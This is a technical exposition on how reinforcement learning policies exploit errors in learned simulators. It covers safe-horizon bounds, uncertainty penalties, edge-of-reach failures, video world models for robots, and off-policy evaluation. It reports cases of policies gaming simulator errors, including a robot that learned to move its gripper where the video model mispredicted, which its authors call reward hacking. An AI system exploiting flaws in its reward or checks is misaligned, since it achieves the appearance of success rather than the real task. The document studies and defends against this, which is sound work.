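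R′(s,a) = F′(s,a) − F(s,a)

R′ rewards whatever π′ does more often than π. The value of π′ under R′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in frequency, which is positive because the policies behave differently. R′ therefore ranks π′ above π, the reverse of their order under the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable. If π is "always take A" and π′ is "always take B1", R′ penalises A and rewards B1. The construction reproduces only one reversed pair from the model's ranking, and a designer would be unlikely to write such a reward.

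The reverse construction can fail. Suppose the true reward is 1 whenever the agent takes action a₁, in every state, and the mistaken reward is 1 whenever it takes a₂. Under the true reward, the policies "always a₁" and "always a₂" are worth 1/(1−γ) and 0. The mistaken reward swaps these values, which makes this a reward hack. But neither policy's value depends on which states follow, so no error in the transition model could reverse their order.

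The distinction affects how people should correct a simulator. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze model that lets an agent pass through a wall. If people are asked which of two simulated runs does better at the task, they may choose the run through the wall because it is faster, which would reinforce the exploit. They will reject that run if they are asked which is more realistic, and the paper's method trains the dynamics model on answers to this second question.

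### A tolerance and a safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies satisfies

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε

A pair counts only if both the real difference and the model's difference exceed the tolerance ε. For A and B1 with the original log, the real difference is 0.2 and the model's is 0.1, so this pair counts only if ε is below 0.1.

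With this version it is possible to rule exploitation out. Let δ be, as before, the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon, with rewards between 0 and 1. The simulation lemma, in the tight form that Lobel and Parr proved, limits the error in any policy's value to

B = h − h / (1 + (h−1)δ)

Adding the two inequalities in the definition and regrouping the terms gives

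[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket is the error in one policy's value, so neither can exceed B. An ε-exploitable pair therefore requires B > ε, and if B ≤ ε there can be no such pair. Setting B equal to ε and rearranging gives (h−1)(h−ε) = ε/δ, whose positive solution is the *safe horizon*:

H = ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula gives H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, so γ can be at most about 0.909. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here.

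| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest γ | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 | 100 |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, keeping the error within 1 out of a possible 100 requires a model that misplaces no more than about 0.01% of the probability in any state.

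Any longer horizon would be unsafe for some problems. Suppose the earlier machine, which earns 1 per step while it runs, has two modes. In reality only the second mode carries the 1% risk of a breakdown at each step, but the model attributes this risk to the first. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe mode is worth 11 and the risky one 10. The model swaps these values, so the modes differ by exactly 1 both in reality and in the model. At γ = 0.99, both differences grow to about 50.

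A search can lose more than the tolerance ε, because a pair of policies doesn't count as ε-exploitable if the model's estimate is only slightly higher for the worse one, however much worse it really is. With ε = 0.15, for example, A and B1 don't count, but a search that chooses B1 loses 0.2. Even within the safe horizon, a search may lose as much as 2ε.

### How much the results say about a trained policy

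The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a training algorithm will find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, and note that their definition also counts policies that are better than their proxy scores indicate. Training is unlikely to find a complicated policy of this kind, because its proxy score is low. They suggest that future work weight each reversal by the chance that training will encounter it.

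The theorem also does not give the size of the reversal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare their bound with the actual reversals for four pairs of models of a three-state problem. The discount factor is 0.9, so values lie between 0 and 10, and a single number determines each policy's action probabilities. Two of the four pairs are exploitable, and they found these by searching through random transition matrices.

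| Relationship between the models | δ | Largest reversal | Bound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is constant | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The bound is far above the actual reversal in every case. The model with the largest δ has a much smaller reversal than the model with the next-largest δ, because the reversal depends on whether the errors change the order of the policies.

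δ is also hard to know, and it could be as high as 1 if even one action has no records. For a single state and action, an analyst needs about 300 steps without a breakdown to be 95% confident that a machine's breakdown probability is below 1%. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need about three million steps, spread evenly across the states and actions, and logged steps are rarely spread that way.

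The maze experiments in *RENEW* show how strict this measure is. After training on 1,600 comparisons between simulated runs, models of 10 × 10 mazes predicted 97.2% of transitions correctly, up from 87.6%. But if a model is certain about even one wrong move, δ is still 1 and the safe horizon is still only 1 + ε. *RENEW* also notes that, in practice, exploitation is concentrated where a model is uncertain, which a single worst-case number can't capture. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead sets a separate planning horizon for each state, based on an estimate of the model's cumulative error nearby.

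Average prediction error isn't a reliable substitute for δ either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction study of a world model on one task, reports that choosing among three trained versions by one-step error would have selected the worst one for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much history they received, so accuracy may not be the only cause.

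### Shorter planning horizons when data are scarce

The safe horizon agrees with an older result in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), which separates two discounts that most analyses treat as one. The evaluation discount is part of the task and determines a policy's true value. The planning discount is used when searching for a policy in the model, and the engineer can lower it.

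Jiang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a lower planning discount to reduced overfitting. With known rewards and a planning discount of 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state can be optimal, whatever the fitted transition probabilities are. As the planning discount rises, more policies become optimal under some transition model, so the search could wrongly select more policies because of errors in the fitted probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of such policies can grow from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 deterministic policies.

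Their bound on the loss has two parts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first is the difference between the two effective horizons, which is an upper limit on the reward that the planner ignores. The second is the loss due to model error, which grows with the planning discount and shrinks with the amount of data. The best planning discount is therefore usually an intermediate value, and it rises with more data. The bound is too loose to calculate that value. If the evaluation discount is 0.99 and the planning discount is 0.9, the first part alone is 90 out of a possible 100.

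The test of this prediction used 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. Each log contained between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions. The average best planning discount rose with the size of the log but stayed below 0.7, an effective horizon of about three steps. In these problems each action leads to one of five states at random, so a choice probably has little effect on the distant future, which makes short horizons look especially good.

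In other tasks, a short horizon can lead to a much worse choice even with a perfect model. Suppose the machine's risky mode earns 1 per step and its safe mode earns 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the safe mode is worth 90 and the risky one about 50. A planner that uses the safe horizon of 11 values the safe mode at 9.9 and the risky one at 10, so it chooses the risky mode. The guarantee against large reversals doesn't prevent this mistake because it applies only to values calculated with the shorter horizon.

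Planning with neural networks shows a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps a planner looked ahead in the same learned model. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 9% to 86% lower than at the usual setting of 6. The planner started again from a real observation after every action, so its errors had less time to accumulate than those of a policy trained on long rollouts.

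Jiang and colleagues also chose the planning discount from the log, by three-fold cross-validation. They split the transitions into three parts, fitted a model to two of them and found the best policy in that model for each candidate discount. They then evaluated these policies, using the true evaluation discount, in a second model fitted to the third part. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and chose the discount whose policies had the highest average value. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount at every log size.

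The second model helps because its errors didn't influence the choice of policy. However, it has errors of its own, and a small validation set can bias the estimated values. The experiment was also favourable because the logged actions were uniformly random. If the log had contained only five tries of B1, a third of the data would have included only one or two of them. A shorter horizon wouldn't help with B1, because the model's error affects the outcome of the first action.

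## Training in a simulator that is known to be wrong

Most learned simulators have a safe horizon much shorter than the tasks engineers care about. Engineers train policies in them anyway and try to limit the damage by lowering the simulated reward where the model is uncertain, keeping rollouts short so that errors have less time to build up, or correcting the model itself. Each defence has drawbacks, and at least one failure that engineers blamed on model errors has another cause.

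### Penalising uncertainty

MOPO, a method from 2020, fits several dynamics models to the log and trains the policy on a reduced reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

In this standard form of pessimism, u(s,a) measures the model's uncertainty, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe as the disagreement among the fitted models, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The formula for the value error shows why it can work. Suppose λu(s,a) is always at least γ times the size of the model's one-step error in value. Let U(π) be the total discounted penalty for policy π in the simulator. The error in the policy's simulated value can't exceed U(π), so the penalised score Ĵ(π) − U(π) is never higher than the policy's real value. If π̂ has the highest penalised score, then for any policy π

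J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − U(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − U(π) ≥ J(π) − 2U(π)

The policy the search finds therefore performs nearly as well as any policy whose penalty is small. Without the penalty, the guarantee holds only if the simulator's error is small for every policy, including those that reach situations where the log has no data.

Nobody knows the true error, so u has to be an estimate. In the running example, a natural choice for a rare action is the standard error of its success rate. For B1, with three successes in five tries, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/5), or about 0.22. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5, so its penalty is zero. With λ = 1, B1's score falls from 0.6 to 0.38 and the search correctly chooses A. But a rare action that happened to succeed four times out of five would still beat A, with a score of 0.62. An action that succeeded all five times would have no penalty, because every model fitted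 to those tries would make the same prediction.

A larger λ protects against more of these accidents but also rejects more good actions. The table shows both effects over all the logs the behaviour policy could have produced. The last column is for a rare action with a true success rate of 0.7, which is higher than A's.

| λ | At least one of ten bad rare actions scores above A | A good rare action scores above A |
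|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 84% |
| 1 | 27% | 53% |
| 2 | 2% | 17% |

MOReL, also from 2020, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the rollout moves to an absorbing state, where it stays and collects no further reward. A threshold based on the number of logged tries would either allow all ten rare actions or forbid them all. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that both methods limit how far a policy can generalise beyond the log, even though such generalisation is one of the main reasons for using a model.

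### Short rollouts from real states

MOPO and many similar methods build on MBPO, a training procedure from 2019. MBPO starts each rollout from a logged state, runs the current policy in the model for only k steps and stores the simulated transitions. It then trains the policy on a mixture of simulated and logged transitions, and repeats. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, at least 95% is still in the right place after five steps, but the guarantee falls to 13% after 200 steps.

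A five-step rollout doesn't show what happens later, so the procedure also trains a network Q(s,a) to predict the return from each state and action. Each update moves the prediction towards

r + γ · Q(s′,a′)

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. Short rollouts don't shorten the effective horizon, so Q has to account for all the reward after the last simulated step.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can fail even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most one position per step, the log covers positions 0 to 10, and rollouts last five steps. The robot can reach position 15 only on the last step of a rollout, so position 15 appears in the data as a next state but never as a state in which the robot takes an action. The update for position 14 uses the predicted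 value of position 15, but no update corrects that value. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

A wrong value at the edge can grow without limit, because a neural network gives similar values to similar states. Suppose the network always values position 15 at 5% more than position 14. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, each full update replaces the value v of position 14 with 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × v. Starting from zero, v passes one million after about 270 updates, although no policy can have a true value above 100. The policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted values, so it moves towards the edge. Sims and colleagues observed this behaviour in experiments.

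### Which failures were not exploitation

To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in existing methods with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. The methods failed on most of the D4RL tasks, although performance should have improved if model errors had been the only problem. With perfect dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO and similar methods drop to zero and all the methods become the same unpenalised procedure. Sims and colleagues also mixed the predictions of the learned and true models in different proportions on one log from a two-legged walker, and MOPO failed as the mixture became more accurate.

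The same unpenalised procedure also fails with a learned model, and engineers had blamed this on policies exploiting model errors. Sims and colleagues found that the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. They would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain the predicted values. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards below 10 can't add up to more than 1,000. In a small test environment, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states fixed the problem.

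This changes the explanation of why predicted values can grow beyond any possible return in methods that combine short rollouts with a learned value network. The cause is the untrained values at the edge of reach. This also changes the explanation of why uncertainty penalties help. States at the edge of reach are usually far from the log, where the models disagree, so the penalty lowers their values as a side effect. Sims and colleagues propose lowering uncertain value estimates directly, and report that their method, RAVL, works with both learned and perfect dynamics.

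The experiment doesn't show that exploitation is rare, because a check on the size of individual rewards can miss it. For example, such a check would miss a simulated walker that wrongly stays upright and so earns ordinary rewards for longer than it should. The explanation doesn't apply to the Take Cover agent, which played whole simulated games and had no value network.

### Starting a video rollout near the difficult moment

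Robotics researchers now train policies inside video models, where long rollouts are a serious problem. The policies are usually *vision-language-action* models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hallucination" for mismatches such as the video showing a successful grasp when the real robot would have missed the object.

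In WoVR, a video model with about five billion parameters predicts the camera images that follow the policy's actions, and a small classifier detects task success from those images. GRPO updates the policy without a value network to predict what happens after the last step, so the edge-of-reach problem doesn't arise. A rollout that reaches the time limit without success counts as a failure.

WoVR limits accumulated errors by starting some rollouts from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail (*keyframe-initialised rollouts*). A rollout from the start of the task has to predict everything up to that point, and may already have gone wrong by then. WoVR uses one such point per task rather than one per recording, to keep the overhead low. The model also receives the first image of the episode at every prediction, to keep the scene from drifting.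 Without this image, a standard measure of image error roughly doubled over 512 frames.

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks whose physics simulator served as the real world. They started from the OpenVLA-OFT policy, fine-tuned on either one demonstration per task or the full set. They compared WoVR with GRPO in the LIBERO simulator and with WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these defences. Each method could use 2,500 trajectories from LIBERO per group of ten tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

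| Method | One demonstration, all tasks | One demonstration, long tasks | Full set, all tasks | Full set, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| GRPO in LIBERO | 44.6 | 14.6 | 89.7 | 85.8 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 96.0 | 91.4 |

In the WoVR paper's own runs of WMPO with one demonstration per task, WMPO improved the average by about 10 points but gained nothing on the long tasks, where its rollouts had the most time to go wrong. WoVR gained 22 points on those tasks. GRPO in LIBERO had perfect dynamics but did worse than both, because 2,500 trajectories are too few for it. Video models can generate as many more trajectories as the available compute allows.

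Keyframe starts explain only a small part of WoVR's advantage. On two of the four groups of tasks, imitation alone averaged 50.0%, WoVR without keyframe starts 79.7%, and the full method 82.5%. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the long tasks, where short rollouts should matter most.

The improvements carried over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, success over 90 trials rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On a less precise AgileX arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. The difference from WMPO on the second arm is nine trials out of 90, which could be due to chance. WoVR also raised the success rate of a stronger policy, π₀.₅, on the AgileX arm from 34.4% to 56.7%.

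### Starting at every stage of a long task

A single keyframe isn't enough for a task with several difficult parts. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into stages and starts rollouts from images recorded at the beginning of each stage. Each rollout lasts only as long as its stage, and a separate classifier checks whether the policy has completed the stage.

Their hardest test was using two robot arms to pack a phone into a box, which takes about 70 seconds and has four stages. When rollouts began at the start of the task, the simulator increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. Rollouts that began at the start of each stage gave estimates closer to the real results. The team then trained a policy in several ways and ran each version 20 times on the robot, always from the beginning of the task.

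| Training | Completed the last stage, of runs that reached it | Completed the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6 of 7 | 6 of 20 |
| Full rollouts, reward for the whole task | 10 of 11 | 10 of 20 |
| Full rollouts, reward for each stage | 11 of 16 | 11 of 20 |
| Keyframe starts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Stage starts, as often as full rollouts reach each stage | 4 of 18 | 4 of 20 |
| Stage starts, equally often | 15 of 16 | 15 of 20 |

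The last two rows differ only in how often training started at each stage. Few full rollouts reach the final stage, so copying their proportions left the policy with little practice at closing the lid. Success on the whole task rose from 30% with imitation alone to 75% with equal sampling. Equal sampling's advantage over keyframe starts, 15 successes against 10, is less certain because each had only 20 runs.

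Zhou and colleagues also changed how the policy explores. GRPO needs some randomness in the actions, and the usual method adds separate noise to each movement in a short planned sequence. This makes the simulated arm jitter in ways that the video model predicts poorly. They instead added the same noise to the whole sequence, which keeps the motion smooth. In two simulated tasks, policies trained with shared noise succeeded 92% and 94% of the time after 50 updates, compared with 74% and 86% with separate noise. Smaller separate noise would also have reduced the jitter, but the policy would have explored less.

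On six other real-robot tasks, training in the video model raised the average success rate from 39.2% to 55.8%. Training required 100 demonstrations and 120 recorded robot runs per task, but no further real data once it began. Stage starts need more preparation, because people must mark the stage boundaries and train a success classifier for each stage. The recordings must also include runs that reached each stage, because those runs provide the starting points for practising it.

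### Reducing the reward for doubtful successes

Engineers can also apply pessimism with video models. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how far a predicted clip is from what would really have happened. They ran the video model on recorded actions and compared each eight-frame prediction with the real images, measuring differences in appearance, depth, motion and overall image quality. They averaged these measures to get a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict H from the generated clip, the actions and two reference images, so it can be used in rollouts with no real counterpart.

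The method multiplies the reward R by a factor that depends on this score:

R̂ = (1 − α · H) · R

With α = 0.3, even a success with the highest possible hallucination score earns 0.7, while a failure earns 0. Training therefore still favours a false success over a real failure. The penalty matters mainly when several rollouts succeed.

In that case, a small difference in the hallucination score can affect the policy as strongly as the difference between success and failure, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, four with H = 0.1 and four with H = 0.2. Their rewards are 0.97 and 0.94, which GRPO rescales to advantages of about +0.94 and −0.94. The advantages would be the same if four rollouts had succeeded and four had failed.

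On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that didn't update its video model during training. The gain came mostly from one group, where success rose from 69.2% to 77.2%. In another group it fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, though a stronger penalty of α = 1 raised it to 66.2%. Finding the better penalty required running the policies in LIBERO itself, just as finding the better temperature in Take Cover required running policies outside the learned simulator.

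In these experiments, WMPO and the reduced version of WoVR both scored much lower on one group of tasks than in the WoVR paper, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable. On a physical humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested the hallucination detector on 50 clips that people had labelled. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip, it scored the hallucinated clip higher 94% of the time. A detector based only on image quality did so 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so sharp images are no evidence that a prediction is right. Detection is harder during policy training, because training can lead the policy to clips on which the detector is wrong. The detector learned from recorded actions, so its errors, like the video model's,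 are likely to be largest for actions that are rare in the recordings.

### Collecting data from the new policy

The most direct remedy is to run the new policy in the real world and refit the model on the results. In the running example, suppose training has raised the probability of choosing B1 to 0.66. Another 100 real episodes would then include about 66 tries of B1, of which about 20 would succeed. Adding these to the original five tries would lower the model's estimate of B1's success rate from 0.6 to about 0.32, and the chance of the estimate staying above 0.5 would be far below 1%. If the behaviour policy ran the 100 episodes instead, it would try B1 only about five more times, and the chance of the estimate staying above 0.5 would be 16%.

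WoVR refits its video model once, halfway through training. It first fits the model to 1,500 trajectories from the original policy and trains the policy, then collects 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy and refits the model. To test whether the source of the extra data matters, Jiang and colleagues also tried taking all 2,500 trajectories from the original policy. On the two groups of tasks in this test, average success was 75.8% with 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, 77.5% with 2,500, and 82.5% when the last 1,000 came from the improved policy instead. The extra trajectories therefore raised success about four times as much when they came from the improved policy.

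Before the refit, the training curves could also diverge, with success in the video model continuing to rise while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as in the calculation with B1. After the refit, the two curves agreed more closely.

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of exploitation that fresh data corrected. A robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the video model didn't accurately predict what would happen there. The cause was an error in the simulator, though the researchers call the behavior reward hacking. They added the policy's real runs to the training data, refitted the video model and retrained the policy from its original version. The new policy pushed the cube more precisely.

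Over two rounds, success at this task rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3%. On a task with a cup it rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the second round added only four successes per task. The experiment also had no comparison with extra data from the original policy, so WoVR's test is better evidence that the source of the data matters.

The kind of failure in the data also matters. Liu and colleagues deliberately included *near-successes*, in which the robot just misses the object. Without these, the share of generated videos showing the correct outcome fell from about 90% to between 54% and 66%.

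Refitting takes about four hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and training the policy for one task takes another 25 to 35 hours. The team left out LIBERO's long tasks because the generated video became too blurry after about 300 frames. The greater limitation is that someone has to run a policy in the real world when it may have learned to exploit the simulator. That is acceptable for a robot pushing a cube but often not for a treatment policy, and an analyst who has only a fixed log cannot do it.

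### Asking which transition looks real

RENEW corrects a model without running the policy at all, by training it on people's judgements of which simulated transition is more realistic. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the model gives to a simulated sequence σ, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

logistic(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the model to predict the person's choices, which makes realistic sequences more probable.

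Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the method needs many of them. A model trained from scratch on randomly chosen comparisons needed about a million labels to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 ordinary transitions. RENEW reduces the number by starting from a pretrained model and choosing comparisons where an ensemble of models disagrees. On the 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels chosen this way gave an accuracy of 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number chosen at random. On 20 × 20 mazes the advantage was smaller, 94.9% against 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 random comparisons made the pretrained model less accurate, while the same number of targeted ones improved it.

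In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics, rather than a person, chose whichever transition was closer to the correct one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a diluted form of ordinary supervised training. People would make mistakes, and might not notice errors less obvious than walking through a wall. Like MOPO's penalty, choosing comparisons by disagreement also misses errors on which all the models agree.

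Random outcomes are a more basic problem. Suppose people choose the more realistic of two outcomes of B1, a success and a failure. If the model's success probability is p, it predicts that they will choose the success with probability logistic(log p − log(1−p)), which equals p. Training therefore sets p to the share of people who find the success more realistic, even though the true success rate is 0.3. If people know that failure is more common and always choose it, p goes to 0. If both outcomes look equally realistic, p goes to 0.5, and B1 appears as good as A. The method is better suited to mazes and sliding puzzles, where each action has one correct result. Even there, the researchers measured only the accuracy and uncertainty of the corrected models, and didn't train policies in them to see whether exploitation decreased.

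## Checking a simulator-trained policy against logged data

When nobody can safely run a policy in the real world, logged data are the only real evidence about it. Importance weighting can be a good way to check a policy trained in a fitted model, because it doesn't use the model's predictions, but only if the analyst uses the right records.

### Why the same log can't expose the error

In the running example, the search chose "always take B1" because B1 succeeded in three of its five logged tries. Weighting those five episodes by 20 gives 0.6, exactly the model's answer, although the true value is 0.3. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, show that in a one-step problem with finitely many actions, the two estimates always agree if the action probabilities come from the log. If action a appears n(a) times in n episodes, its estimated probability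 is n(a)/n, so each of those episodes has a weight of π_e(a) · n/n(a). Together they contribute

The estimates can differ in longer problems. Suppose that after B1 reaches the good state, the agent also has to press a button to collect the reward, and the behaviour policy presses it half the time. If it pressed the button in two of the three episodes that reached the good state, those two each get a weight of 20 × 2 = 40 and the weighted estimate is 0.8, while the model still gives 0.6. If it pressed the button in only one, the weighted estimate is 0.4. These differences come entirely from chance in the button presses, so the lower estimate is not evidence that the model is wrong. Averaged over the possible button presses, the weighted estimate is 0.6.

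Flexible models also break the equality. A neural network shares information between similar states and actions, so its prediction for B1 may not match B1's own average. A network that estimates the behaviour policy can overfit the log. Hanna and colleagues add that, over several steps, the share of logged trajectories that follow a particular path usually differs from the product of the estimated action probabilities along that path. The reused log is still not independent evidence, because both estimates depend on the same three lucky successes.

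An analyst can reuse the log to evaluate a policy chosen with it if the margin of error covers every policy the search could have chosen. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives such a margin for finite problems. It applies the statistical argument only to quantities that don't depend on the policy, so the margin holds for all policies at once, but it can be very wide. In the running example, a standard bound that covers all ten rare actions with 95% confidence has a margin of √(ln(10/0.05)/(2 × 5)), or about 0.73. This makes B1's lower bound −0.13, which is too low to be useful. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 265 tries of each rare action, or 5,300 episodes.

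### How large a held-out log has to be

If the analyst instead uses episodes that played no part in fitting the model or choosing the policy, the weighted estimate for B1 is right on average, but with 100 such episodes its standard error is about 0.24. Each success of B1 adds 0.2 to the estimate, and the log will contain 1.5 successes on average. There is a 19% chance of three or more, which would again give an estimate of 0.6 or higher.

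With about 260 episodes, the true value of 0.3 would be two standard errors below the model's prediction of 0.6. Showing that B1 is worse than A takes about 590 episodes, because their values differ by only 0.2. At these sample sizes, the estimated gap will still be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of seeing a two-standard-error gap, the analyst needs about 530 episodes in the first comparison and 1,190 in the second.

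Li and colleagues divide the variance into a part due to random rewards and a part due to chance variation in how often each action was taken. For B1 these are 4.2 and 1.71 per episode. In a large log, using the observed action frequencies removes most of the second part and lowers the 260 and 590 episodes to about 190 and 420. They also prove that in large samples no estimator can have a worst-case variance below the first part.

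### Lower bounds with a guarantee

Before deploying a policy, an engineer usually wants a lower confidence bound on its value. Weighted returns make this difficult because most are near zero and a few are very large. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested several bounds on 100,000 trajectories from a 20-step version of Mountain Car, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, although the largest in the data was about 316 and the average was 0.191. A standard bound, whose margin grows with the largest possible weighted return, was −5,831,000.

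Their solution is to cut off each weighted return X at a threshold c, giving Y = min(X, c). Since X can't be negative, cutting off high values can only lower the average, so a lower bound for Y is also valid for X. If V is the sample variance of Y, the bound with confidence 1−δ is

average(Y) − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

A low threshold discards much of the policy's value, while a high one makes the last term large. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the trajectories to choose the threshold c and the rest to compute the bound, because c must not depend on the data it is applied to. On the Mountain Car data, this method gave a lower bound of 0.154.

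The bound still needs a lot of data. In a simulation of online advertising, the new policy earned 0.086 clicks per trajectory and the old one 0.0765, and it took two million trajectories to establish the improvement with 95% confidence. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the bound stayed near zero in small samples and suggested that a tight one might need ten million trajectories. In the running example, if a rare action really had a success rate of 0.7, the lower bound would typically need about 4,000 held-out episodes to rise above A's 0.5. A low bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is bad.

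Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use a normal approximation instead. The approximation would cut the 4,000 episodes to about 900, but it gives no guarantee. It also requires the variance of the weighted returns, and *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that estimating this variance from the same weighted sample adds uncertainty.

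### Testing several candidates

Engineers often have more than one policy to test. If they test two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of a wrong approval, the chance of at least one wrong approval can rise to 10% (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, 2015). For k tests, this chance is at most k times the error rate of each test, as Thomas clarified in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017).

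The simplest correction is to replace δ in the lower bound above with δ/k, which divides the permitted error probability equally among the k candidates. Testing ten candidates then takes about 62% more episodes than testing one, and testing a thousand takes nearly three times as many. This is practical for a shortlist, but a search in a simulator may consider infinitely many policies.

Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log to find one candidate policy and test it once on the rest, so that the test data don't influence the choice of candidate. If the candidate fails, their method returns no policy. An engineer who revises the policy after a failed test and tries again on the same records has to count that as another test, because those records have now influenced the choice.

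### When the log and the policy barely overlap

Policies that exploit a model tend to choose actions that the log rarely or never contains, so logged data is least useful for checking the policies that most need it. In the earlier task with ten choices, about one logged episode in 1,000 matches the policy "always take A". The exploiting policy takes a particular rare action at about eight of the ten choices, and only about one logged episode in 100 billion matches it.

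A low effective sample size is a warning sign of this. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* derives a lower bound with a margin of about 4.4 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, for returns between 0 and 1 at 95% confidence. For B1 and 100 held-out episodes, the effective sample size is 5, so the margin is nearly 2. A margin of 0.1 would require an effective sample size of about 1,900.

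An engineer can improve the overlap by testing a policy closer to the behaviour policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* considers mixtures of the old policy and a new one. On 100 episodes, a policy that follows the behaviour policy half the time and otherwise takes B1 has an effective sample size of about 17, compared with 5 for "always take B1". The test then applies only to the mixture.

Missing actions can also make a bad policy look good. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so these patients' records get weights near zero, and most of the deaths barely count in the estimate. Partly for this reason, the researchers decided not to use off-policy evaluation for their own sepsis policy.

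Suppose a log covers 100 critical patients, all treated, and 100 milder patients, none treated. Fifty of the critical patients die, as do ten of the milder ones. With a reward of 15 for survival and −15 for death, the doctors' decisions earn an average of 6 per patient. The self-normalised estimate for "never treat" is 12 because it uses only the milder patients. The average weight of 0.5 would reveal that the critical patients are excluded, but the effective sample size of 100 would not.

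### When the records leave something out

A policy can be unsafe even when the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is high, because the weights can correct only for differences in the recorded states. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, which doctors can see but don't record. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the milder patients and 20% of the severe ones. Without the drug, 90% of the milder patients and 50% of the severe ones survive, and the drug lowers both rates by five percentage points. Treating everyone would lead to 65% survival, and treating nobody to 70%.

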